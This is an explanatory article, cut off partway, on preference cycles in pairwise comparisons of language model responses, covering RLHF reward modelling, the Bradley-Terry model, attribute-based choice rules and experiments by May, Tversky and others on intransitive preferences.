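# Preference cycles in comparisons of language model responses

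## What is a preference cycle?

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise judgements that form a loop, such as when someone prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle of three options is also called a cyclic triple. Each option loses to one of the others, so none is best, and no ranking agrees with all three judgements.

Economists and psychologists studied such cycles long before language models existed. The mathematician Kenneth May, in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), used them to challenge utility theory, which gives every option a number for how much a person wants it. Such numbers always put the options in order, but May argued that people's preferences in many economic situations have no such order. The problem has returned because developers of AI assistants collect millions of comparisons between responses and usually reduce them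 to one number per response.

### How comparisons train a language model

A language model first learns to continue text, which does not yet make it an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the right name, then digresses to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

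Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method for turning a language model into something that answers questions. In Lambert's description, developers first train the model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes how Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, and chose the better one using Meta's criteria. The annotator also marked the size of the difference, on a scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". A person who compares responses this way is called a rater. Developers also use language models to make these comparisons, and a model used this way is called an AI judge.

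A scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers adjust it until the responses that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. Its purpose is to grade responses that nobody has compared. The last step trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. This training moves probability towards responses with high rewards. In the standard version, a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

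RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference data are still used, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the text in the model's training corpus. Comparisons matter most for tasks without an answer key, where one response is usually better than another in some ways and worse in others.

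### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt asks how compound interest works, and a model produces three responses. Response A is short and correct but leaves out a good deal. Response B covers everything but has a small mistake and is hard to follow. Response C is a pleasure to read and fairly complete but has the most mistakes. An attribute is one respect in which a rater can compare the responses. The responses rank as follows on three attributes.

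| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Suppose a rater cares equally about all three attributes and picks whichever response is better on more of them. She picks A over B because A is more accurate and clearer. She picks B over C because B is more accurate and more complete. She picks C over A because C is more complete and clearer. She has made no mistake, but her preferences form a cycle.

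This is the usual explanation of cycles in the literature on language models. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. The cycle in the example depends on how the rater combines the attributes. If she had scored each response out of ten on each attribute and compared the totals, her preferences could not have formed a cycle, because totals can always be ranked from highest to lowest.

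### Transitivity, for one choice and for many

Transitivity is the property that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle violates it.

The definition suits a rater who always gives the same answer to the same question, but actual raters sometimes change their answers. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, noted that people who face the same choice several times often vary in what they pick, even when nothing has changed their taste. If a rater compares A with C ten times and picks C six times, it is unclear from the definition which one she prefers. Tversky therefore defined a person as preferring one option to another if she chooses it more than half the time.

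Transitivity then needs a definition based on how often each response is chosen. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. A researcher can use it to test a rater who wavers, because it depends only on the majority choice over many repetitions, and an occasional change of mind does not count as a violation.

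Choices can form a cycle when they are pooled, even if each one follows a consistent ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a story about a doctoral student named Jim, who keeps offering his adviser a choice between two places to meet. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim begins to doubt that she is rational. But she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her choices on any given day follow a consistent ranking by distance.

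Her three rankings have the same pattern as the table above. A rater who looks only at accuracy on Mondays, completeness on Wednesdays and clarity on Fridays would produce exactly the adviser's figures. In this pattern, which we call the even cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons.

Tversky wrote that inconsistency alone cannot account for violations of weak stochastic transitivity. The adviser is a counterexample, so this is wrong as a general rule. We would need data to tell whether the people in Tversky's own experiments resembled her.

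### Three sources of an apparent cycle

A cycle in a dataset of comparisons may come from a rater whose own preferences are cyclic, from pooling sets of judgements that are each consistent, or from random error. The labels can look identical in all three cases.

The rater who counts attributes has a cycle in her own preferences. If she judges the same three pairs again next week by the same rule, she will produce the same cycle.

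Pooling judgements can produce a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters each rank the three responses, one caring only about accuracy, another only about completeness and another only about clarity. Each rater's ranking is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle in majority judgements is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French theorist who described the paradox in 1785. Jim's adviser produces the same pattern on her own, with her judgements on different days taking the place of different raters. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model's repeated answers can also come from several competing sets of preferences, which can look incoherent when combined even though each set is transitive. A thousand labels from one AI judge therefore do not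 necessarily reflect one consistent point of view.

Random error alone can also produce cycles. A rater may firmly rank the responses A, B, C but give the wrong answer on each pair one time in ten, by misreading or clicking carelessly. If her mistakes are independent, she will produce a cycle in 9% of her passes through the three pairs. Someone who guesses every time produces one in 25% of passes, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) addresses how to separate such noise from real cycles.

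Forced choices add to the noise. A rater who has no preference between two responses must still pick one, and her picks will split close to evenly. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that choices near 50% are especially likely to produce artificial majority cycles, and that in small samples, researchers using the usual tests will often mistake these for real ones. In preference data, the obvious place to expect such cycles is among pairs that a rater marks as negligibly different.

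Repeating the comparisons can remove cycles caused by error. If a rater has a fixed ranking and, for each pair, picks the response she ranks higher more often than not, her majority choices converge on that ranking as repetitions increase. Repetition does not distinguish one rater's cycle from one created by pooling several raters' judgements, since both persist. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know who made each judgement, and preferably when.

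The size of the majorities can also show whether a mixture of rankings could have produced them. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, state a condition known as the triangle inequality. For three options, it requires that the rate at which A beats B, the rate at which B beats C and the rate at which C beats A add up to no more than 2. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of those three verdicts, so no mixture of rankings can agree with more than two on average. The condition assumes that the same mixture of raters judged every pair and that no rater made a mistake.

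The win rates in the even cycle add up to exactly 2, so consistent raters can produce it, but only if they divide equally among the three rankings in the table. In the uneven cycle, A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. These add up to 2.1, which no pool of consistent, error-free raters can produce, whatever the raters care about. If error is ruled out, at least a tenth of the judgments must come from raters whose own preferences form a cycle.

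Choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. He therefore picks C over A 30% of the time, so the total is again 2.1, above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that shifting location could not explain this pattern. There is therefore more reason to doubt the rationality of Bob's adviser than that of Jim's.

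Most preference data cannot be used to check for cycles. A cycle can only appear if someone compares all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with two responses per prompt cannot contain one. In other datasets, raters rank a whole list of responses and developers then split the ranking into pairs, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice. Pairs from a single rater's ranking cannot form a cycle, because the ranking already puts the responses in order. The absence of cycles in either kind of data is not evidence that the raters' preferences were transitive.

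### One number per response

Standard reward modelling does not try to separate these sources. Halpern and colleagues observe that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a common truth. The usual way to write this down is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of about 0.7 raises the better response's chance to two thirds, and a lead of about 2.2 raises it to 90%. The model can therefore account for disagreement among raters, since a split vote corresponds to rewards that are close.

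A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle, because r(A) would have to be greater than r(B), r(B) greater than r(C), and r(C) greater than r(A), and no three numbers can satisfy that. Two recent papers on alternatives to the model, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), start from this limit. The limit applies to both the even cycle and the uneven one, and more data or a larger network would not remove it. A developer who fits the model to either cycle will still get three rewards, but they will misrepresent at least one of the comparisons.

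## How can a rater who weighs several attributes end up in a cycle?

A rater who compares total scores still cannot produce a cycle if she gives some attributes more weight than others. Suppose she multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a total, T. She prefers A to B when T(A) is greater than T(B). For her preferences to form a cycle, all three of these margins would have to be positive:

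T(A) − T(B), T(B) − T(C), T(C) − T(A)

Each total appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three margins add up to zero. They therefore cannot all be positive, as a cycle would require.

For example, we can score the three responses about compound interest on each attribute, giving 3 points to the best, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the worst.

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
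|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the rater weights the attributes equally, the three responses tie. If accuracy counts double, A totals 9, B totals 8 and C totals 7, so the rater ranks them in that order. Other weights give other rankings, but no set of weights gives a cycle.

Tversky pointed out that the proof covers any rule, not just adding, that gives each option a single value and always prefers the higher one. A rater could multiply her scores, or judge each response by its weakest attribute, and her preferences would still be transitive. She could also make mistakes, like the person in the baseline model of *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), who adds up attribute values but sometimes picks the worse option. That model is the Bradley-Terry model with the total as the reward.

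A cycle can therefore occur only if a response's value depends on what the rater compares it with. If A has one value when compared with B and another when compared with C, the terms in the sum no longer cancel. Mezzadri and Woodford, in *Sources of Imprecision*, trace this dependence to people comparing options attribute by attribute. Several ways of doing so lead to cycles.

### Counting attributes

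The simplest way is to pick whichever response is better on more attributes, as the rater in the original example did. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May applied the paradox of majority voting to one person's choices, with attributes in place of voters. He asked students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth, and he attributed the cycles in their answers to choosing whoever was better on two of the three.

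A rater who counts the attributes each response wins ignores the size of each difference. A leads B by one point on accuracy and one on clarity, and trails by two on completeness. Adding these differences would give a tie, but counting attributes makes A the winner, two to one. For the same reason, the cycle would remain even if A scored 100 for accuracy, because C would still beat it on completeness and clarity.

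A rater who uses fixed weights can still end up in a cycle if she counts only which response wins on each attribute and ignores the size of the difference. Suppose accuracy has 40% of the weight, completeness 35% and clarity 25%, and she picks the response whose winning attributes have more total weight. A beats B on accuracy and clarity (65%), B beats C on accuracy and completeness (75%), and C beats A on completeness and clarity (60%). The cycle disappears if one attribute has more than half the weight, because that attribute then decides every comparison.

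Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied the counting rule to benchmark results, with metrics in place of attributes and language models in place of responses. Their main data came from HELM, a framework that evaluates language models on several metrics. The data covered 23 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, three older models had the following results, where lower is better for time and length.

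| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six. With 23 models, that gives up to about 35,000 combinations of three models and three metrics per subject. One cycle was enough for a subject to count, so the result does not mean that most comparisons were cyclic.

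The same researchers also measured how often majorities were transitive for chosen sets of models and metrics, and found far fewer cycles. Majorities were transitive in 93.65% of cases overall. With three models and three metrics, they were transitive in 98.3% of cases, compared with 94.4% for random rankings. Three accuracy metrics practically never produced a cycle, since they mostly agreed with one another, but one accuracy metric combined with two efficiency metrics gave transitive majorities in only 80.84% of cases, across model sets of various sizes. On OpenML, another benchmark collection, comparing seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and test time gave a transitive ranking on only 40 of 80 datasets.

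Disagreement between metrics does not always lead to a cycle. One condition that Gordienko and colleagues tested is single-peakedness, which requires that the options can be ordered along a line so that each metric has a single peak and ranks options lower the further they lie from it. For three options, this means that one of them is never ranked last. On questions about human aging, each of three metrics ranked a different model first, but GPT-4-0613 was never last and beat both of the others by two metrics to one. The compound interest example does not meet this condition, because every response is worst on at least one attribute.

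These results show that conflicting criteria can easily produce majority cycles. The researchers chose the counting rule themselves and applied it to benchmark scores, so the results are not evidence that raters count attributes. Some of the metrics, such as running time, would not appear in the text a rater reads.

### Ignoring small differences

Tversky constructed a cycle from only two attributes, using a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it decides on the more important attribute unless the difference there is too small to matter, in which case she decides on the other one. A difference is too small if it is no greater than a threshold, ε. His three options have these values:

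| Option | Main attribute | Secondary attribute |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

On the main attribute, x and y differ by ε, which does not exceed the threshold. The person therefore compares them on the secondary attribute, where x wins by 6ε to 4ε. Similarly, y and z differ by ε on the main attribute, so y wins on the secondary attribute by 4ε to 2ε. But x and z differ by 2ε on the main attribute, which exceeds the threshold, so z wins. The person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

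Tversky gave the example of an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores are within three points of each other, he treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Tversky thought such a rule would be particularly appealing when people cannot measure the main attribute precisely.

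A rater judging long responses can end up in a cycle if she ignores small differences in accuracy. Suppose she compares three summaries of a court ruling. One is elegant and has two factual errors, one is readable and has one error, and one is clumsy and has none. She cares most about accuracy, but she doubts that she can count errors exactly, so she ignores a difference of one and picks the better-written summary. She therefore prefers the elegant summary to the readable one, and the readable one to the clumsy one. But the elegant summary has two more errors than the clumsy one, which is too large a difference for her to ignore, so she prefers the clumsy one and her preferences form a cycle.

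Tversky gives a similar example about price. A man plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which raises the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. Another $47 for a radio and $64 for power brakes also seem negligible. After more extras, the car costs $2,593, and the man realises that he would rather have the simplest version than pay $504 for the extras.

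The rater's cycle arises because she applies her threshold to the difference between two summaries, so the same error can be negligible in one comparison and decisive in another. Coarse judgement alone would not cause a cycle. Suppose she first sorted the summaries into acceptable ones, with at most one error, and unacceptable ones, and used style only to choose within a group. She would still ignore some differences of one error, but each summary would stay in the same group whatever she compared it with. She would rank the readable summary first, the clumsy one second and the elegant one last.

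### Weights that depend on the pair

A rater may also give each attribute more or less weight depending on how much it stands out. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, propose that people focus more on the attributes on which their options differ more. In their model, a person who is choosing from a set of options C values option c at

Ũ(c, C) = Σₖ g(Δₖ) · uₖ(cₖ)

Here uₖ(cₖ) is the option's worth to her on attribute k, and Δₖ is the gap between the highest and lowest worth in the set on that attribute. The function g gives an attribute more weight when this gap is larger. When there are only two options, Δₖ is the size of the difference in worth between them on attribute k.

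In the simplest version, the rater weights each attribute by the gap between the two responses' scores on it. When she compares A with B, the gaps are 1 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 1 for clarity. A is worth 3×1 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 7 and B is worth 2×1 + 3×2 + 1×1 = 9, so she picks B. When she compares A with C, accuracy has the largest gap. A is worth 9 and C is worth 7, so she picks A. A's scores are the same in both comparisons, but its value rises from 7 to 9 because the weights have changed. By the same arithmetic, she picks C over B, which completes the cycle.

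Her preferences form a cycle, but it runs in the opposite direction from the one that counting produces.

| Comparison | Adding with equal weights | Counting attributes | Focusing on large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Tie | A | B |
| B and C | Tie | B | C |
| C and A | Tie | C | A |

In each comparison, one response has two leads of one point and the other has a single lead of two points. A rater who counts leads prefers the first response, while a rater who focuses on large gaps prefers the second. Kőszegi and Szeidl call the second tendency a bias toward concentration. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* uses a version in which the weight is the gap raised to a power θ. If θ is zero, all the weights are equal and the responses tie. Any θ above zero, however small, reverses the counting rater's cycle.

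Some evidence suggests that people focus in this way. Kőszegi and Szeidl cite research in which residents of both the Midwest and southern California wrongly predicted that Californians would be more satisfied with life, because they concentrated on obvious differences such as climate. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Carlson and Wengström (2021) tested the assumption directly in controlled experiments and report that larger differences attracted more focus.

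Other evidence suggests that large gaps can count for less than their size implies. *Pairwise Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) starts from findings in neuroscience that the brain encodes quantities relative to one another. In their model, an attribute on which x scores xₙ and y scores yₙ adds xₙ / (xₙ + yₙ) to the value of x. This fits the well-known finding that many people would drive twenty minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 jacket. When the rater compares A with B using the scores above, A's value is 3/5 + 1/4 + 2/3, or about 1.52, and B's is about 1.48. A narrowly beats B, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the cycle runs in the same direction as the one that counting produces.

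The direction of a cycle is therefore a clue to its cause. Landry and Webb note that 17 of May's 62 students had cycles in the counting direction and none had the reverse, which makes a focus on large gaps an unlikely explanation in that experiment. This pattern does not prove that the students counted, since pairwise normalization would also produce it.

### Which ways of comparing attributes are transitive?

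Tversky put these ways of choosing into a common framework, which he called the additive difference model. The person takes one attribute at a time, finds the difference between the two options, and converts it into an advantage or disadvantage. She then adds these up, and prefers x to y if

φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0, where δᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)

In this formula, uᵢ(xᵢ) is the value she places on x's level of attribute i, so δᵢ is how far x leads y on that attribute. The difference function φᵢ determines how much that lead counts. It is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), so an advantage for one option is an equal disadvantage for the other.

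If each φᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant, the model adds up scores with fixed weights. For a rater who focuses on large gaps, φ(δ) = δ · g(|δ|), so doubling a lead more than doubles its importance. Pairwise normalization also fits the model if uᵢ is the logarithm of the score, although doubling a lead then less than doubles its importance. Counting and the lexicographic semiorder are extreme cases. Counting gives every lead the same value, however small, while the semiorder keeps φ for the main attribute at zero until the lead exceeds the threshold.

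Tversky proved exactly when the model is transitive. The answer depends on how many attributes vary between the options:

- With one attribute, it is always transitive.
- With two attributes, it is transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t. The two difference functions must be identical apart from a change of units.
- With three or more attributes, it is transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, meaning φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive tᵢ.

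With two attributes, the condition φ₁(δ₁) = φ₂(tδ₁) is enough for transitivity. Under it, the rater prefers x when φ₂(tδ₁) is greater than φ₂(−δ₂). Because φ₂ is increasing, this happens exactly when tδ₁ + δ₂ is greater than zero, which is a fixed-weights rule. So a rater who focuses on large gaps in the same way for both attributes is transitive when there are only two. Pairwise normalization is also transitive with two attributes. Landry and Webb show that a rater who follows their model then prefers x to y exactly when x₁x₂ is greater than y₁y₂, so each option has a single value. The semiorder produces a cycle with two attributes because it ignores small differences on one but not on the other.

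With three attributes, two small leads can be weighed against one big lead. Suppose the rater uses the same function φ for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Then A beats B if 2φ(1) is greater than φ(2), and the same condition decides whether B beats C and C beats A. She has the cycle that counting produces if 2φ(1) is greater, and the reverse cycle if φ(2) is greater. She avoids both only if a two-point lead counts exactly twice as much as a one-point lead.

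Tversky stressed that cycles can arise even when a person uses all the information in every comparison. A rater can consider accuracy, completeness and clarity each time, and use the same difference functions throughout, yet still form a cycle because one of those functions is curved. The usual explanation of cycles, that different attributes dominate different comparisons, is therefore too narrow, since it suggests that the rater attends to one attribute and then another.

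The theorem guarantees a violation somewhere among the possible options, but not necessarily among the three a rater sees, so it does not imply that such cycles are common. If φ is the square root of the lead, the original scores still produce a cycle, but raising A's accuracy from 3 to 6 makes A beat both B and C, and the cycle disappears. When difference functions curve gently, cycles should occur mainly among responses whose strengths and weaknesses nearly balance. Tversky acknowledged that cycles could be very hard to find without knowing the functions.

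Comparing attributes one at a time can lead to cycles, but it makes choosing easier. Tversky observed that judging the difference between two candidates' intelligence is simpler than judging the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. People can also simplify the choice by cancelling differences that seem about equal. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that one's better style makes up for the other's better location, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money. Landry and Webb cite eye-tracking studies in which people typically compared options in pairs, on one attribute at a time.

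The way the options are presented may also affect which method people use. Tversky argued that voters are more likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate when candidates appear separately and present their views on every issue. They are more likely to compare candidates issue by issue when the campaign takes up one issue at a time, with each candidate responding. He did not test this effect in his experiments. By this reasoning, a rater who scores each response separately should be less prone to cycles than one who puts two side by side and works through a list of criteria.

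## Do people really hold cyclic preferences, or do they make random mistakes?

The rules described so far could lead a person to form a preference cycle, but only experiments can show whether people do. Economists and psychologists have run these experiments since the 1950s and still disagree about what they found. Most of the experiments used options much simpler than a page of text, such as gambles or short descriptions of people. But raters' choices are just as hard to interpret, because anyone who makes many choices will make some mistakes and sometimes change her mind.

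### May's marriage partners

May described three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z, to 62 college students. The partners' order changed with the quality being compared, in the same pattern as the three responses about compound interest.

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

According to Moscati, the students saw only two partners at a time, saw the pairs at different times, and could not say they were indifferent. Seventeen of them (27%) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, while no student chose the reverse cycle.

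If all 62 students had flipped coins, about eight would have produced each of the two possible cycles. The total of 17 cycles is close to what coin-flipping would give, but all 17 went in the direction May predicted. If those 17 students had been guessing, the chance of this would be 1 in 131,072. The result also counts against an objection that Moscati found in the later literature, that the cycles arose because May did not allow indifference. Indifferent students would have produced both cycles about equally often.

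Careless mistakes are harder to rule out. Suppose a student cares only about intelligence and ranks the partners x, y, z. One mistake, on x and z, gives her the cycle that May observed, but the reverse cycle would take two mistakes. The same holds for students who care only about looks or only about wealth, so mistakes would also favour one direction. However, if these students make mistakes at the same rate e on every pair, they produce the observed cycle at a rate of e(1 − e)², which never exceeds 15%. To reach the observed 27%, they would have to make most of their mistakes when comparing their favourite with their least favourite, where mistakes should be rarest.

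May asked about each pair only once, so his data cannot show whether the 17 students would have made the same choices again.

### Early replies to May

The economist Andreas Papandreou did repeat his questions. Moscati describes how 18 students chose between bundles of four tickets, such as three basketball games and one symphony concert, or two of each. They made 135 choices in each of six sittings over two and a half weeks. Papandreou tested a stricter condition than weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that a student who usually chooses x over y and y over z also chooses x over z at least as often as y over z.

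At least 704 of 810 cases, or 87%, were consistent with this condition. Papandreou called the evidence overwhelming, although he did not know the statistical properties of his test and so could not say how many violations would count against transitivity. His bundles also gave students little reason to form a cycle, because someone who likes basketball more than music can prefer whichever bundle has more basketball tickets. The partners in May's study had conflicting strengths, so the two results are compatible.

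In a study published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose tested whether the same cycles recur. He had 74 students compare every pair of 13 crimes and say which was more serious, then do it again two months later. Rose counted 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, and only three students had none. Over 90% of the cycles from the first round did not recur, and Rose attributed these to carelessness. The rest involved crimes that the students had judged very close in an earlier ranking, so he concluded that the students had been indifferent between them and had picked at random.

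Rose's figures fit this explanation. Each student compared 13 crimes, which form 286 sets of three. If each cycle involved three crimes, only 1.6% of these sets were cyclic. A student who guesses among three equally serious crimes has a one in eight chance of repeating a given cycle, so some cycles should recur even if none reflects a real preference. But Rose did not choose the crimes to conflict on several attributes, so although his study shows that many cycles are accidental, it does not show that May's were.

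The economist Gordon Tullock objected differently, arguing that May's cyclic students could still rank all three partners if they saw them together. But asking for a ranking rules out a cycle in advance, and the ranking would not show which of their earlier choices was a mistake. Seeing the third partner might also change how a student compares the other two, and an experiment described below found an effect of this kind.

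### Tversky's gambles and college applicants

Tversky set out to find conditions that reliably produce cycles, not to measure how common they are. His main experiment used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
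| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles had nearly identical discs. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the chances differed more. This is the semiorder rule from the previous section.

Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates. He kept the eight who chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier answers. Six of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five. One participant chose a over b in 75% of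 trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, yet chose e over a in 85% of trials.

Another participant explained that he chose the higher payoff when the difference in probability was small and the higher probability when the difference was large. Tversky asked whether this might lead to cycles, and he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two hypothetical applicants to admit to college. Each applicant had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He kept the 15 students who mostly chose by ability when the gap in ability was large and by the other scores when it was small. He then estimated how large a gap each student ignored and made new applicants to match.

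Each student judged the new pairs three times. Their majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in 31% of the sets of three applicants. Tversky calculated that inconsistent choices alone would produce violations in about 20% of the sets, while the semiorder predicted 30%. None of the students had realised that their preferences were cyclic, and one who saw his own cycles said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

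Selecting participants this way is reasonable for showing that some people form cycles repeatedly, but it doesn't show how many do. Tversky also gave the gambles to 36 undergraduates he had not selected, and 13 of them met the criterion from his first screening. Only six did when he widened the differences in probability, and eight when he narrowed the differences in prize. The number of apparent cycles depended heavily on the spacing of the gambles.

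### Could a changing ranking explain these cycles?

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Tversky's participants may have resembled Jim's adviser, who always had a consistent ranking but sometimes switched to a different one. A participant might care more about the prize on one trial and more about the chance of winning on the next.

The test used the triangle inequality, under which the three win rates around a cycle add up to at most 2. Five gambles give 20 such inequalities. A changing mixture of rankings can explain a person's underlying choice rates if and only if all 20 hold.

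The participant who chose e over a 85% of the time also chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. These rates add up to 2.15, which is 0.15 above the limit of 2. But each rate comes from only 20 choices, so the total has a standard error of about 0.17, and the excess could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that this participant violated six of the 20 inequalities. Their joint test of all 20 gave a p-value of 0.34, so a changing ranking could produce violations this large quite often.

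Only one of the eight participants violated the inequalities significantly (p = 0.01). This person chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, and these proportions sum to 2.35. Another participant was at the 5% threshold. Since Tversky had selected the eight from a larger group for their apparent cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that even the one significant result may be due to chance.

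Tversky's original tests also had a statistical problem. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one violation of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. A later Bayesian analysis by Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson nevertheless supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the explanations compared in that analysis did not include a changing mixture of rankings.

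They also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected for apparent cycles. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set used Tversky's prizes, adjusted for inflation, another had equal expected values, and the third offered prizes such as books and coffee. Of the 54 sets of choices, one for each student and set of gambles, only two significantly violated the triangle inequalities, and both came from the same student. A test at the 5% level would produce two or three such results by chance.

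This is good evidence against the view that Tversky's gambles give most people cyclic preferences, but weaker evidence that the students had rankings at all. Someone who flips a coin for every choice also satisfies every triangle inequality, because win rates of 50% add up to 1.5 around any cycle of three. Regenwetter and colleagues' data include cases that look like this. They counted the cyclic triples across each student's 20 rounds, out of a possible 200. Coin-flipping would produce about 50, and one set of choices that fitted their model perfectly had 49.

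They use such cases to warn against counting cycles, and they are right that the count alone does not show whether preferences are cyclic. But the same cases also show that a good fit to their model does not establish that a person had a consistent ranking each time she chose.

### Estimating errors from repeated choices

Birnbaum (2021) argues in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that the triangle inequality can give the wrong answer in both directions. Suppose a person always ranks the options A, B, C, but makes mistakes on 10% of her choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. She chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%. The total is 2.1, so she violates the triangle inequality even though her ranking never changes. Bob's adviser, whom Regenwetter and colleagues considered the less rational of the two, has exactly these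 figures, so he could also have transitive preferences and sometimes make mistakes.

In Birnbaum's other example, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle a third of the time, and ranks them A, B, C the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out on average, so she chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C two thirds of the time each. These rates satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though her preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

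Win rates alone therefore cannot settle the question. Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses the whole pattern of answers and asks each question at least twice in a short session. It assumes that a person's real preferences stay the same within the session, so that any change in her answer is a mistake. If she makes mistakes at rate e, and the mistakes are independent, she gives different answers to the same question at a rate of

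P(reversal) = 2e(1 − e)

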